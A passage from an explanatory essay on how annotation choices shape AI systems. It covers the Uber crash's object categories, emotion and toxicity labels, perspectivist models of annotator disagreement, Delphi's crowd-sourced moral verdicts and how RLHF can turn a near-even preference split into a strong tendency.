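According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software sorted the objects it detected into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", and set goals by category. A vehicle or bicyclist in a traffic lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane. Objects in the "other" category had no goal, and the software predicted they would stay where they were. Pedestrians had no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk.

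The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but it stopped using them whenever it reclassified the object. The table shows how the woman's classification changed.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
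| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

All this time she was walking across the road. Her earlier positions would have shown this, but the software stopped using them each time it changed her category, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. When it kept a category long enough to use her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane instead of across it, because that was the goal it assigned to the category.

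The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent hard braking for false alarms, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Within the software's braking limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact could therefore have been just early enough.

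Classifying her correctly might not have been enough. The *Vehicle Automation Report* found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. But according to the NTSB's final report, the software might have predicted a path across the road from her measured speed if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so only briefly or intermittently, it would have had neither a goal nor a usable history for her.

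This was a design decision, not an annotator's error. Uber's developers chose what each category implied and what information the software would discard when a category changed. Better training labels might have made the classifications more stable, but they would not have changed those rules. The developers wrote the rules as if people obeyed a traffic law. At the site, a brick pattern on the central strip looked like a footpath, although signs told people not to cross there, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

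The ontology was one cause among several. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact, but the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. Uber's system also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changes. In the company's simulation, the revised software classified the pedestrian correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The revision included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

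### Emotion labels on faces and voices

An annotator's prediction that a pedestrian will cross can be checked against what the pedestrian does, but no later event reveals whether an annotator was right about a feeling. Annotators see a face or hear a recording and usually choose a label from a short list such as anger, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Some projects also ask how pleasant or intense the emotion is. In both cases, annotators report how the person seems to them, so the label is a perceived attribute.

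Even annotators on the same project often disagree. For AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the web, two annotators labelled the same 36,000 pictures and chose the same category for 60.7% of them (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017). Agreement between raters was also low for IEMOCAP, a standard dataset for recognising emotion in speech, for which Busso and colleagues (2008) recorded ten actors and reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 studies, lists the subjectivity of emotion labels among the sources of bias in speech systems.

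Cultural differences add to this. In 2002 the psychologists Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady pooled the existing experiments and found that people recognise the emotions of people from other cultures better than chance, but were on average 9.3 percentage points more accurate when the person expressing the emotion came from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This in-group advantage was smaller between groups with more contact. The psychologist David Matsumoto objected that many of the experiments had not shown that the groups' expressions were equally clear, so part of the gap could come from the pictures. An average can also hide large differences on single items, such as the JAFFE anger pose that far more Japanese participants than Americans recognised.

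Many of these experiments used posed expressions and counted an answer as correct if it named the emotion the person was asked to show. They therefore measure how well people recognize a pose, not how well they can tell what someone feels. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than expected by chance. But expressions of the same emotion vary considerably between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation, and similar faces can express different emotions. A model could therefore match its annotators' labels perfectly and still be wrong about what a person feels.

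### The EU's ban and the case for perceived emotion

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Recital 44, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, gives both a scientific reason for the ban and one based on power. Expressions vary between cultures, between situations and even within one individual, which makes the systems unreliable and hard to generalise. Employees and students are also in a weak position to refuse, and intrusive systems could lead to unfair treatment. The imbalance of power better explains why the ban covers only work and education, since the scientific objection would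 apply equally in a shop. That imbalance would also remain if the models became accurate.

The Act does not count pain or tiredness as emotions, so the ban does not cover systems that detect drowsy drivers. Software may also detect a smile, provided nobody uses the smile to infer a feeling. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to biometric data such as faces and voices, so software that analyses only written text is exempt. Under the guidelines, a call centre may not track its employees' anger by voice, but it may track its customers'. Emotion recognition outside work and education is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk.

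Developers can defend emotion labels by stating exactly what the labels measure. A film studio may want to know whether audiences will hear a dubbed line as angry, and a nervous speaker may want to know how he comes across. In both cases, other people's judgments are the right ground truth, because what the actor or speaker feels doesn't matter. Given the in-group advantage, the studio should recruit annotators from the film's intended audience. The same argument supports labels for perceived race.

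This defence is sound, but it depends on everyone who later uses the labels keeping the word "perceived". JAAD's labels lost a similar distinction within two years, when a table described the direction of a pedestrian's head as awareness. A manager who reads that an employee "sounds angry" may well conclude that she is angry, however carefully the label was named.

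## Toxicity ratings and models that keep annotators' disagreement

Whether a comment is offensive depends on its readers, much as whether a dubbed line sounds angry depends on its audience. Websites use classifiers to find comments that insult or threaten people, and chatbot developers use similar ones to screen replies. These classifiers are trained on short texts rated by annotators, who usually don't know who wrote a text or for whom.

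Jigsaw, a Google unit that publishes widely used collections of rated comments, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. To apply this definition, an annotator has to decide what the writer is doing, to whom, and how that person will take it. For example, "You're unbelievable" can be praise or an attack, and a slur between friends who have reclaimed it has a different meaning than it does from a stranger. The label therefore records a guess about an exchange between people, even though it looks like a property of the text.

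Annotators also have to guess at the intent behind mild sentences. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate people's answers, includes a conversation in which a chatbot asks whether someone is going to be okay and then writes that it is glad everything worked out. The person answers "Yes", and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Annotators had to judge whether this reply was unsafe for any reason. It could be considerate or an attempt to make the person feel guilty, and they could not tell which from the text alone.

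### Annotators' beliefs and their ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the US how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts contained swear words, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The annotators also answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes. One of these attitudes was racist beliefs, which the researchers measured using statements that deny racial inequality or express resentment of minorities.

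The table shows how strongly annotators' attitudes correlated with their average ratings. A dash means the paper reports no significant or nearly significant correlation.

| Annotator's attitude | Prejudiced posts rated racist | African American English rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
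| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that scores on the racist beliefs scale account for about a third of the variation in ratings of how racist the prejudiced posts were. The scores account for less than 1% of the variation in ratings of the posts in African American English, so this experiment only weakly supports the paper's claim that people with racist beliefs find the dialect more toxic.

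The correlation is strong partly because some of the posts express opinions close to those the scale measures. One prejudiced post, for example, asks why there is no white history month, and someone who shares that opinion is unlikely to call the post racist. The result still matters because a classifier trained on that person's ratings will learn to let such posts through.

Annotators' race predicted their ratings much less well than their beliefs did. On average, Black annotators rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators rated them 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 58% of the time.

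In a second experiment, which was closer to ordinary annotation, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. People with racist beliefs again gave prejudiced posts lower ratings. This time conservatives also rated African American English as more offensive and more racist. However, some of these posts contained swearing, which conservatives had also disliked in the first experiment. Black and white annotators did not differ detectably in their ratings of the dialect in either experiment.

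Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. For prejudiced posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators who held fewer (0.17). The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and the researchers call this comparison a pilot.

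### Chatbot safety and offence in 21 countries

Most projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to show how opinion divides. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected more than a hundred. They had 123 people in the US judge 350 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. Everyone answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made that person's overall verdict "unsafe". The team removed 19 annotators for poor work, which left 104 verdicts per conversation. Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

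A safety expert had also judged each conversation. The expert's label differed from the annotators' majority on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these (30% of all conversations) the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe". The experts belong to the group that writes the guidelines, so they may apply them more strictly. But majority vote also makes an "unsafe" label less likely, since a reply counts as safe even if 40 out of 104 people consider it unsafe.

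Differences between ethnic groups depended on how the researchers measured agreement. Latino annotators agreed with one another most when the measure corrected for chance, while white annotators agreed most when the measure was the share who chose the most popular answer. A second set contains 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from a pool of 173 people in India and the US.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited much more widely for *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate 4,554 English comments from Jigsaw's collections on a five-point scale starting at 0 (not offensive at all). At least three people from every region rated each comment. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and in China and its neighbours (both 0.80).

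Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, but the differences were small. The largest was less than a third of the standard deviation of individual ratings. The regions still differed, though somewhat less, among the half of participants who had read a definition of extremely offensive language.

On some comments, small differences reversed the label. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, gives examples, including a comment that blames feminism for transgender athletes. A majority found it offensive in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in India, East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa or Western Europe. A project that recruited only in the first four regions would give the comment the opposite label from one that recruited only in the other four. But with as few as three people per region, one person can decide a regional majority,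 and the team picked its examples from the comments that divided the regions most.

Participants could also answer that they did not understand a comment. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Americans and Australians are unlikely to have understood English comments less well, so the answer probably reflects willingness to admit confusion as well as actual confusion. Davani and colleagues left these answers out of their other analyses, as most projects do, which removes a larger share of some groups' judgments than of others'.

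### What perspectivism claims

In 2015 Lora Aroyo, who later led the chatbot study, and Chris Welty published "Truth Is a Lie", which disputed seven "myths" of annotation, including that every example has a single correct label and that disagreement between annotators is a sign of bad work. In 2020 Valerio Basile announced the end of the "gold standard", a single set of correct labels, and a year later he and several colleagues argued that tests of models should also take disagreement into account. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) credit Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Basile with turning these criticisms into the programme of perspectivism. Plank's work on human label variation extended the case to data, training and testing together, and to tasks that look less subjective than judging insults.

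Perspectivism does not imply that every rating is right. Someone can think an annotator is wrong to find a racist joke harmless and still want a record of his rating. Nor does perspectivism imply that each group should get its own rules. Davani and colleagues state that a group's readiness to call text offensive is not by itself a reason to moderate differently for that group.

### From soft labels to models of individual annotators

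The older way to handle disagreement was to infer a single correct label. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a statistical method that estimates both the most probable correct label for each item and how often each annotator gets labels wrong. It gives less weight to annotators who often disagree with the others. This works well when there is a correct answer, but it treats a Black annotator who is alone in recognising a racist allusion as unreliable.

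Soft labels avoid this, but a model trained on them can predict only how many people will find a comment toxic. To predict which people will, researchers have to keep each annotator's ratings separate.

The most direct method gives the model one output per annotator. A shared network turns each comment into a list of numbers, and a small final layer for each annotator uses those numbers to predict the probability that the annotator would call the comment toxic. Training compares each output only with that annotator's labels. The shared network learns about language from everyone's labels, and the final layers capture how people differ. But a dataset with thousands of annotators needs thousands of final layers, and the layer for someone who rated 20 comments has little data to learn from.

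Annotator embeddings scale better. The model represents annotator j by a short list of numbers, e_j, and one function shared by all annotators combines it with the comment:

p(label | comment i, annotator j) = softmax(φ(h_i, e_j))

Here φ produces a score for each label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the lists along with the rest of the model, so annotators who rate alike tend to end up with similar lists. The model can then use what it learned from one annotator to predict another's ratings.

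*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) built on this idea. It used 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4. Its model combines information about the comment, the individual annotator and the annotator's groups, such as gender, race and politics, to predict how every annotator in the pool would rate a new comment.

The person running the system then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women. The program draws matching annotators at random and averages the ratings it predicts they would give, without the annotators reading the comment. It repeats this many times and reports the result of the median jury.

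### One comment and two juries

In an invented example, a woman posts a video of herself repairing her car, and a stranger comments, "Bless you for trying, sweetheart." Five annotators rate the comment's toxicity as 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2. If 1 or more counts as toxic, the majority label is "not toxic", and a model trained on majority labels gets no information about the two ratings of 2.

Suppose a jury model predicts an average rating of 0.6 from men and 1.5 from women, and that ratings from people of the same gender have a standard deviation of 1.1.

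| Who decides | Calculation | Verdict | Share of random juries that would answer "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five annotators | 2 of 5 object | not toxic | – |
| 8 men and 4 women | (8 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.5) / 12 = 0.9 | not toxic | 38% |
| 4 men and 8 women | (4 × 0.6 + 8 × 1.5) / 12 = 1.2 | toxic | 74% |

The last column assumes that jury averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.1 / √12, or about 0.32. Even with eight men, more than a third of juries would call the comment toxic, because each jury's verdict also depends on which men and women the program draws. Reporting the median of many juries reduces the effect of chance.

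Gordon and colleagues' program can also show a moderator how close a decision was by searching for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. In the example, replacing one of the eight men with a woman raises the average to 0.975, which is not enough, but replacing two raises it to 1.05, which reverses the verdict.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries and could analyse the choices of 16. Compared with the original pool of annotators, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. These juries changed 14% of the classifications, the figure that Munir and colleagues cite. But the changed verdicts are predictions that nobody checked with real juries. All the moderators were also under 35, so older moderators might have chosen differently.

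### Describing an annotator in words

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) represent each annotator with a short text instead of an embedding, which is a list of numbers that people can't interpret. A language model reads some of the annotator's past ratings and describes the values that might explain them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model, trained for this task, uses the description to predict the annotator's answer to a new item.

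To measure how much a description helps, the team compared the second model's average cross-entropy on new ratings with and without it:

usable information = loss without the description − loss with the description

They measured the value of demographic details and of raw past ratings in the same way. For instance, if the loss is 0.80 with no information about the annotator, 0.70 with past ratings and 0.73 with a profile, then the profile keeps 0.07 / 0.10 = 70% of the information in the ratings. On the four largest datasets in the study, profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the information the model could use from past ratings, but much of the variation between people remained unpredictable.

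A person can read and correct a profile, which is an advantage over an embedding, but it is harder to establish whether the profile is true. Many different values can lead to the same ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may pick one arbitrarily. For example, someone who rates insults as harmless may value free speech or may just be used to hearing them.

The team tested whether the predictions followed from the wording of the profiles. They gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted answers, and it matched them correctly 80 to 96% of the time. But Gemini had also written the profiles, so it is unclear whether people would find the link equally obvious.

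### Scoring a model without a single right answer

Accuracy against the majority label rewards a model for ignoring the minority, so researchers need other scores. They can compare the predicted share of annotators who choose each label with the actual share, or compare each annotator's predicted answer with their actual answer. A model can do well at predicting shares and badly at predicting individuals' answers. If half the annotators find a comment toxic, a model that gives everyone a probability of 50% gets the shares exactly right but doesn't predict which annotators object.

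Cross-entropy is an awkward score for predictions of how annotators split between two labels, because its lowest possible value depends on how much they disagree. A perfect prediction scores 0 on a unanimous comment but ln 2, or about 0.69, on an evenly divided one. A model can therefore look worse on one dataset than on another only because the annotators disagreed more. Xu and Jurgens also cite research showing that cross-entropy may penalise similar errors unequally.

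The third Learning with Disagreements contest, held in 2025, scored models separately on predicting the share of annotators who gave each answer and on predicting each annotator's answer. It used distance measures instead of cross-entropy. Its four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and sentence pairs from *VariErr NLI*, whose annotators had reviewed their own labels. Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi won both parts by giving a language model examples of each annotator's earlier answers. Their result fits the finding that past ratings contain more usable information than value profiles.

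Gordon and colleagues measured how far, on average, predictions of individual people's ratings were from the real ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard model, which makes one prediction per comment for everybody, was off by 0.90 points, and theirs was off by 0.61. They also tested both models on 550 panels of ten people who had rated the same comment. Their model was off by 0.27 points when predicting a panel's average rating, compared with 0.41 for the standard model, so modelling individuals improved predictions of the average too.

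### How much a demographic group predicts

Gordon and colleagues also tested a version of their model that was given annotators' demographic groups but not their identities. Its error was 0.81 points. Demographic information therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement from 0.90 to 0.61, and information about individuals accounted for the rest.

In the 21-country study, differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in ratings, differences between countries 2.9%, and differences between regions 0.7%. People agreed barely more with others in their region than with people elsewhere. For North America, the reliability score was 0.14 within the region and 0.11 between it and other regions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

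Sorensen and colleagues found that demographic details gave only small and statistically insignificant gains on most of their datasets, except for a survey of US political opinions, where knowing someone's politics naturally helps. When the team sorted the annotators of the chatbot conversations into two groups by value profile, the grouping kept 60% of the usable information and predicted ratings better than country did. The two groups differed mainly in their general sensitivity to toxicity. When the team used four groups, each had nearly the same demographic mix.

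Recruitment still matters, because averaging many ratings cancels much of the variation between individuals but leaves differences between groups in place. In the car-repair example, gender explains only about 14% of the variation in an evenly mixed pool, yet the mix of men and women determines the verdict. A single prediction for everyone can also be much less accurate for one group than for another. In Gordon and colleagues' study, the standard model was off by 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the researchers' own model was off by 0.65 and 0.62.

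The figures are evidence against predicting a person's ratings from demographic details alone. A model given only the information that someone is a conservative woman has to predict that she will give the average rating among conservative women, and Xu and Jurgens warn that such predictions can turn into stereotypes.

### Mistakes and dissent

A model trained on every rating also learns from careless ones. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four tasks in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time, so some ratings that seem to reflect a personal view would change if researchers asked again.

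Most projects first try to remove careless annotators. Davani and colleagues mixed in five comments they considered undeniably inoffensive and excluded anyone who failed even one of these checks. Aroyo and colleagues looked for annotators who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Checking for identical labels catches people who click without reading, but it could also exclude someone who honestly thinks nothing a chatbot writes is unsafe. Aroyo's team admits that separating sincere beliefs from error needs more work.

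A model can do part of this sorting itself by treating a repeated pattern differently from a single odd rating. Suppose that someone's ratings are on average d points higher than other people's over n comments. If annotators' lasting tendencies vary with variance τ² and single ratings contain random noise with variance σ², the best estimate of this person's tendency is

d × nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

With τ² = 0.25 and σ² = 1, the model treats 20% of the difference as real after one rating and 83% after twenty. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and according to Xu and Jurgens the most successful models of disagreement use some form of it. It filters out random slips but not consistent mistakes, so an annotator who reads the scale upside down will look like someone who consistently disagrees with the others.

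Partial pooling also pulls predictions for unusual people towards the average. This may help explain a result from 15 algorithms run on 46 English datasets. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that the algorithms did better on annotators who tended to agree with others. Disagreement was measured by how often other people had given the same text a different label. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5% of the squared range of the scale, give or take about 0.9 percentage points. On a scale from 0 to 4, this adds 0.4 to the mean squared error.

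Predictions were not significantly worse for people who had provided fewer ratings, which surprised the researchers. This comparison was between different people, so it does not show that someone could withhold ratings without affecting the predictions about them.

The finding about dissenters is a problem for methods meant to represent minority views, but it may partly reflect careless annotation. Annotators who click at random often disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict their ratings. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the original projects to have removed such annotators, and did not test how much of the effect comes from noise. Some of their algorithms also predict averages, so they must fail on unusual annotators, although the effect remained when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

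They suggest that dataset builders who want better predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. That would probably raise the scores, but partly by removing the disagreement these models are meant to capture.

### Acting on one answer

The main objection to perspectivism is practical. A website has to remove a comment or leave it up, and a chatbot has to send a reply or hold it back. If the system must act on one answer, keeping the annotators' disagreement seems only to postpone resolving it.

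Gordon and colleagues accept that someone has to decide whose ratings count, and argue that the decision should be explicit. They point out that a standard classifier already has a jury, made up of whoever labelled the training data. In their dataset, 74% of those people were white. When a moderator chooses the jury, people can examine it, dispute it and change it without collecting new ratings. The jury can also vary by subject, with more women when a comment is about women.

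Another reply is that many systems have more than two options. A website can remove only the comments that nearly everyone finds toxic and send comments that people disagree about to a human moderator. Sap and colleagues suggest having software explain what a post implies about a group of people, which they think would help moderators more than a score alone.

These replies are good reasons to keep the ratings, but they don't settle who should be on the jury. Giving women eight seats in the car-repair case seems reasonable because the comment is aimed at a woman, but a site could use the same software to fill its jury with people who see nothing wrong with racist posts. Xu and Jurgens find that most fairness research in this field reports differences between groups without stating what a fair result would be. The approach also requires more ratings and more personal information about annotators,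 who may not want a company to infer their values.

Still, the objection does not justify discarding individual ratings before training, because nobody can recover them from a majority label. Anyone who keeps them can calculate the majority later. The same applies to the preference ratings that developers use to train chat models.

Keeping the ratings does not change the questions, however. Every juror in the car-repair example rates toxicity from 0 to 4, and none can answer that the comment is patronising but belongs on the site. The problem is clearer in the chatbot study, which treats engagement with a controversial political topic as a safety failure. An annotator who notices such a topic but considers it harmless can answer "yes", which makes the overall verdict "unsafe", or deny that the topic is there.

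## Delphi and preference data: moral judgments collected from crowds

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a model called Delphi online. Visitors typed in an action, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returned a short verdict, such as "it's bad". Delphi labels behaviour of any kind, much as a toxicity classifier labels comments, and it learned its verdicts from annotators' opinions of right and wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how Delphi was built and reports over four million queries from the public. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compares Delphi with newer models and adds a version that also applies explicit moral rules.

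### From a story to a phrase

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, about 1.7 million examples that they converted from five existing datasets.

| Source | Examples | What people did | What Delphi learned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations | the writer's own verdict, such as "it's rude" |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | wrote a moral and an immoral way to reach the same goal | the first action is good, the second bad |
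| Scruples | 28,296 | compared two situations | which one is more acceptable |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | rated online posts as offensive or lewd | posting such things is bad |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | judged short, uncontroversial scenarios | the action is good or bad |

The situations in Social Chemistry came from two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Annotators read a situation and wrote rules such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". Jiang and colleagues split each rule into an action, which became Delphi's input, and a judgment, which Delphi learned to predict. They could make six examples from one rule: the action alone, the action with its background, each of these two phrased as a question, the full rule, and the rule with its judgment reversed. Social Chemistry has 292,000 rules, so the 1.7 million examples come from far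 fewer human decisions.

The conversion also changed what some labels meant. An annotator who rated a post as offensive had not said that posting it was wrong, but Delphi was trained to call it wrong. The researchers wrote the list of phrases used as verdicts for such posts. ETHICS had avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing, so its examples show little of how people disagree about morals.

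Delphi's judgment of an action depends heavily on how the person who writes the prompt describes it. The same action can have several descriptions, as with Anscombe's man at the pump, and a model that receives only one has no access to the others. Jiang and colleagues show that Delphi responds sensibly to many changes of wording. It rates "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. But it also rated torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel and torturing one "if others don't see it" as okay, although the two phrases describe the same act.

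The annotators were mostly educated white people in the United States, yet one of Delphi's tasks was to predict whether "general society" agrees with a statement. Jiang and colleagues had no access to the original annotators and relied on what the earlier papers reported about them.

### Accuracy, failures and a test for bias

Delphi classifies a described action as good, bad, or up to the individual, and adds a few words of text. Its class matched the annotators' label in 80.4% of cases, or 93.5% when "good" and "up to the individual" were merged. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 66.1% on the merged version.

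The 92.8% that Jiang and colleagues emphasise for Delphi equals the average of two results from a test in which three crowdworkers voted on whether its answers were plausible. They describe the figure as agreement with the annotators' judgments, but a plausibility vote is easier to pass because people tend to accept an answer they are shown. On the plausibility test, GPT-3 scored 75.2% with three examples in its prompt and 82.8% with thirty, while GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. The often-quoted 60.2% for GPT-3 without examples isn't directly comparable, because it comes from matching classes.

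Jiang and colleagues conclude that models need explicit moral teaching. The scores support a narrower conclusion, because Delphi had trained on over a million examples from the same annotators whose judgments it was tested on. GPT-3 improved when given a few more examples, which suggests that it trailed Delphi partly because it was unfamiliar with the format and with those annotators' habits.

Other failures were easy to find. Delphi labelled practising drums acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and it labelled genocide acceptable "if it creates jobs". It rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents as acceptable but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Within days of the launch, the website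 had a disclaimer, and visitors later had to tick three boxes before asking anything.

To test for bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, which gave 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the sentences overall, 6.1% of those about wealth and social class, and none of those about gender or sexual orientation. When the sentences were reworded to say that people "should have" the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%, so some of the original disagreements may have been descriptions of an unequal world.

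This test is easy to pass, because a model can agree that women have the right to equal pay and still judge a woman more harshly than a man for leaving her children with a relative. Jiang and colleagues did not compare verdicts on the same action when different kinds of people perform it.

They tried to reduce the bias by training a new version, Delphi+, on 78,131 queries from the public, many of them about race, gender or religion. At least three annotators saw Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The error rate on the rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Showing annotators the existing answer probably preserved some of Delphi's mistakes. But the team kept conflicting answers as separate examples instead of taking a vote, so some disagreement remained in the training data.

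### Description and prescription

Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object that Delphi's data mix several kinds of judgment. Delphi answers "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a religious rule. They also doubt that anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. In the journal version of the Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues defend their broad selection by citing psychologists who find no coherent line between moral and social rules. This is a reasonable defense of the coffee example, but a poor one of the allergy example, because medical advice is neither a moral nor a social rule.

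The more serious objection is to averaging people's judgments. Researchers who record that some people approve of an action and others condemn it are describing a disagreement, but training a model to return the most common verdict turns that description into guidance on how to regard the action. Talat and colleagues argue that conflicting judgments are to be expected in a description, but that there is no common measure for combining them as moral claims.

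Jiang and colleagues reply in a revision of their paper, where they compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views by country since 1981 without endorsing them. They say Delphi is for research and that nobody should use it as a moral authority. They also deny that conflicting inputs are a fatal problem. Many philosophers start from intuitions that contradict one another and revise both the intuitions and their principles until these fit together, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not do this.

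The comparison with a survey fits Delphi's training data better than Delphi itself. A survey reports who answered, when, and what share gave each answer. Delphi returns "it's rude" without indicating who holds that view or what share of people do. Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to guide a model that writes stories. Their program scored the story with each of five possible next sentences added, and kept the sentence that gave the highest score for "good" minus "bad". Predicted approval from crowdworkers therefore determined which of the other model's sentences were used. This is a prescriptive use of the labels, though it may do no harm in a short story.

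Reporting percentages would make Delphi a better description, but it wouldn't fully answer the objection, because someone must still choose how to act on the percentages, as they must with toxic comments. Tests of newer models have the same limit. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and report that these tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments.

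### How a preference becomes a rule of behaviour

Developers of chat models routinely turn judgments into behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers annotators choose. The chat model then learns from these scores, much as EgoCaptioner did from its own.

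In the usual method, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

As with soft labels, the loss is lowest when this probability equals q, the share of annotators who preferred A. Solving for the scores gives

r_A − r_B = ln(q / (1 − q)).

At this stage the scores only describe the annotators. In the next stage, developers reward high scores and penalise the chat model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty and the model used to give A and B equally often, the best it can do is to choose A with odds of

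(q / (1 − q))^(1/β).

In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot what to do about her widowed father, who can no longer live alone. Answer A compares care homes. Answer B assumes he will move in with her and suggests how to prepare. In one group of annotators, 80% prefer A, and in another, 30% do. The table uses β = 0.1.

| First group's share of the pool | Annotators who prefer A | How often the trained model gives A |
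|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 12% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% |
| 70% | 65% | 99.8% |

The second stage turned a nearly even split into a strong tendency to give one answer, even though nobody took a majority vote and the reward model preserved the annotators' shares exactly. Soft labels alone therefore can't prevent this effect. With β = 1, the model would have given each answer as often as annotators preferred it, but developers usually want a model that gives good answers more reliably than that. Real training covers many prompts and answers, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

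### Datasets that record who chose

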